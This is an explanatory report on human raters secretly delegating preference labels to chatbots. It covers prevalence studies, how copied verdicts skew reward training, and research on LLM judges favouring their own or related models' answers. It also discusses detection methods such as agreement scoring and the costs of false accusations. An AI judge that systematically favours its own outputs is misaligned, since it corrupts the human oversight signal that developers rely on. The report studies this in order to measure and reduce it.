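The two Prolific figures come from different tasks and methods, so they don't show that AI use fell. Only four people make up the 8%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests some were working together or were the same person.

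Asking people not to use AI helps somewhat. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a direct request combined with showing the abstract as an image cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. Useless answers, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, replaced some of the AI use and made up 29% of responses.

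All these studies measured AI use in written answers. A preference label takes one click, which makes guessing easier and leaves no pasted text to detect. The rate of AI use in paid comparisons could therefore be much lower or higher.

### Commercial raters

There is no comparable estimate for the raters that AI developers hire, but some of them do use a model for the work. In the Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, Mercor's spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. Mercor requires time-tracking software partly to prevent this, but the software may not detect a rater who consults a chatbot on a phone.

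*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reports on contractors who work on OpenAI's models. One said that people used AI "all the time" and regularly lost their jobs for it. Another admitted using AI and shared a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

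These accounts don't specify how many labels came from AI or which chatbots the contractors used. Some projects have more than ten thousand contractors, so even a small percentage using chatbots could mean hundreds of people.

### What a copied verdict rewards

When raters copy a chatbot's verdicts, training rewards the model for whatever the chatbot tends to pick. Suppose 20% of raters do this, and the chatbot picks the answer closer to its own style 70% of the time when two answers are equally good. The other raters have no preference. The answer in the chatbot's style then wins 54% of the labels, which gives it a reward advantage of about 0.16. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, training raises the share of the model's outputs in that style from 50% to 69%.

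A factual mistake can do more damage. Suppose the chatbot wrongly classes ibuprofen as safe to take with blood-pressure tablets, and 40% of raters copy its choice. If 70% of the other raters correctly choose answer A, it gets only 42% of all labels, even though most raters who judged for themselves chose it.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels. The reward signal halved only when between a sixth and a third of the labels were corrupt, which suggests that a little delegation to models does limited harm. But the standard accuracy score hardly changed, so a developer relying on it could miss a serious loss of signal.

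### Do models favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to choose its own outputs. One explanation, described in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), is that a model gives higher scores to wording it would be likely to produce, which would also favour related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers too highly. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low.

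The size of the effect varies widely between models. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' scores for their own answers with other judges' scores on a set of difficult prompts, and found differences ranging from −38% to +90%.

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To separate bias from quality, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with known answers and looked at pairs in which only one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, chose its own answer to a maths problem, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

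In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) dispute that this second figure shows favouritism. A model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less likely the judge was to choose it than its own.

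| Judge and task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54% | +20 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65% | +23 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 33% | −5 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | −18 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only about a tenth of the measured self-preference remained after this correction, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some bigger models still showed large effects, though the first row is based on only 20 problems. These percentages are averages of the judge's probability of each vote, so they aren't directly comparable with the 86% that Chen and colleagues found. Both papers tested models that are now well behind the best, and newer judges may behave differently.

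For a developer whose raters secretly delegate to a chatbot, the dispute matters less than it seems. A label that favours a wrong answer does the same harm whether the chatbot favoured its own work or failed to understand the question. The second explanation may be worse for the developer, because if the chatbot and the model in training are similar, they probably fail on many of the same questions, the ones where the developer most needs an independent opinion.

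### Secret and open use

Developers also use AI judges openly, as in Constitutional AI. The labels can look the same as those from raters who delegate to a model, but developers have much more control over the process.

| | Rater delegates secretly | Developer uses an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the model and instructions | Each rater | The developer |
| Price | A human rater's pay | The cost of running the model |
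| Known biases | Developer can't correct for them | Developer can measure and reduce them |
| What the label counts as | A human opinion | A model's opinion |

If raters use a model openly, the developer can show the judging model each pair twice in opposite orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, as Chen and colleagues did. It can also reserve one family of models for judging, although *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* warns that bias may persist because different models learn from overlapping text. Having the judge reason at length before deciding is a less certain remedy. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results with their correction, and some Qwen models became more biased.

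Lambert thinks developers rarely need to train a special model for judging, because AI companies already train leading models extensively to judge. A rater who delegates may use one of these models too, but the developer doesn't know which one or what the rater asked it.

Raters who secretly use a model also spoil the labels that developers need to test an AI judge. Suppose a judge agrees with honest raters 70% of the time. If 30% of the supposedly human labels come from the same model as the judge and always match its verdicts, measured agreement rises to 79%. The judge looks more reliable only because the developer is partly comparing the judge with itself.

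### When the chatbot is the better rater

Some raters would improve their labels by delegating to a model. The half-careful rater described earlier, who favoured length, chose the better answer only 45% of the time when it was shorter. A chatbot that was right 80% of the time on such comparisons would be far more useful. Almost any chatbot would also do better than the contractor who told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output, to sabotage the training.

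The research also gives some support to AI judgement. Chen and colleagues found that models that were better at solving a type of task were also better at judging answers to it. In the Prolific experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries classified as AI-written kept 40% of the abstracts' important keywords, compared with 31% for the others. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that, for summaries and helpful dialogue, people had no significant preference between models trained on AI feedback and models trained on human feedback.

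People who delegate work to a model may not do it carefully. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of participants flagged for AI use passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots answered the question correctly, so the flagged participants who failed it had probably answered it themselves without paying attention.

The AI-written summaries were also more alike. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* describes human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as biased with little noise. Buying more labels from raters who copy the same chatbot therefore adds little.

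A developer can get the benefits of both human raters and models by combining them openly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a project to collect preference data in which people guided language models in labelling comparisons. Their labels matched a trusted set of human labels more closely than labels from people or models working alone did. For a question about ibuprofen, a model could find the relevant leaflet and a rater could confirm that it says what the model claims.

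### Detecting copied labels

Reviewers on the OpenAI projects look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and work finished very quickly. An internal document obtained by Cox forbids them to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and tells them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue".

Speed may be a poor clue to AI use. Participants flagged by Xu and Malkin took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, although the difference could be due to chance. The researchers' impressions of the writing were more useful. Of the people they suspected from the text alone, 80% had also been flagged by the copying records or had admitted using AI, but the researchers missed 11 flagged participants.

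Asking raters whether they used a model catches some delegation but misses much of it. None of the 150 Prolific participants in that study admitted using AI, though the researchers had promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. Asking a suspected rater to justify an old label is also unreliable. People failed to notice 91% of the time when Wu secretly swapped their choices, so an honest rater may well defend a label they never gave.

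When a rater only chooses between A and B, there is no writing to examine. For this case, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) extends the kind of agreement score that Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed. The developer first has a chatbot label the same comparisons. Then, among comparisons that the chatbot labeled the same way, the developer measures whether two raters agree more often on the same comparison than on different ones.

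Suppose the chatbot picks the longer answer in 100 comparisons and is wrong in 25. If honest raters are always right, the scores are:

| Rater | Matches an honest colleague on the same comparison | Matches on different comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges honestly | 100% | 62.5% | 0.375 |
| Copies the chatbot | 75% | 75% | 0 |

The score rewards raters only for what they know beyond the chatbot's verdict. Two raters who both copy the chatbot agree every time, but they score zero because their answers also agree across different comparisons.

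Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real preference labels, replacing some raters with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. The method scored a randomly chosen original rater above a randomly chosen cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65 to 70% for the other methods. It works best when the developer uses the same model as the cheats. It is much less reliable against raters who form their own opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's answer.

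### What a false accusation costs

Some of the original raters scored below the average cheat in that test. They may have been careless or cheated too, but they may also have been given difficult comparisons. A developer that dismissed everyone with a low score would probably dismiss some honest people.

The share of flagged raters who are innocent depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a test catches 80% of raters who delegate to a model and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 8% of 1,000 raters delegate, the test flags 64 who delegated and 46 who didn't, so about 42% of those flagged are innocent. If 84% delegate, that share falls to about 1%.

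A rater suspected of using a model can lose the job. The document obtained by Cox tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because this would help cheats hide, but it also leaves an honest rater with little to answer. The Outlier contractor who was flagged, apparently by mistake, waited three months for a manager to intervene. At 20 hours a week and $45 an hour, three months without work would mean $11,700 in lost pay.

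False accusations also weaken the deterrent. If honest raters face a 5% risk of dismissal, delegating raises the risk by 75 percentage points instead of 80. Raters who fear suspicion might also work more slowly than necessary or write less polished explanations.

A developer can reduce these costs by checking flagged labels instead of dismissing the rater. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including people they suspected of using AI. A developer could similarly pay for suspicious labels, leave them out of training and have someone else redo a sample. At $1 a label, mistakenly setting aside 100 labels from an honest rater would cost the developer $100 and the rater nothing.
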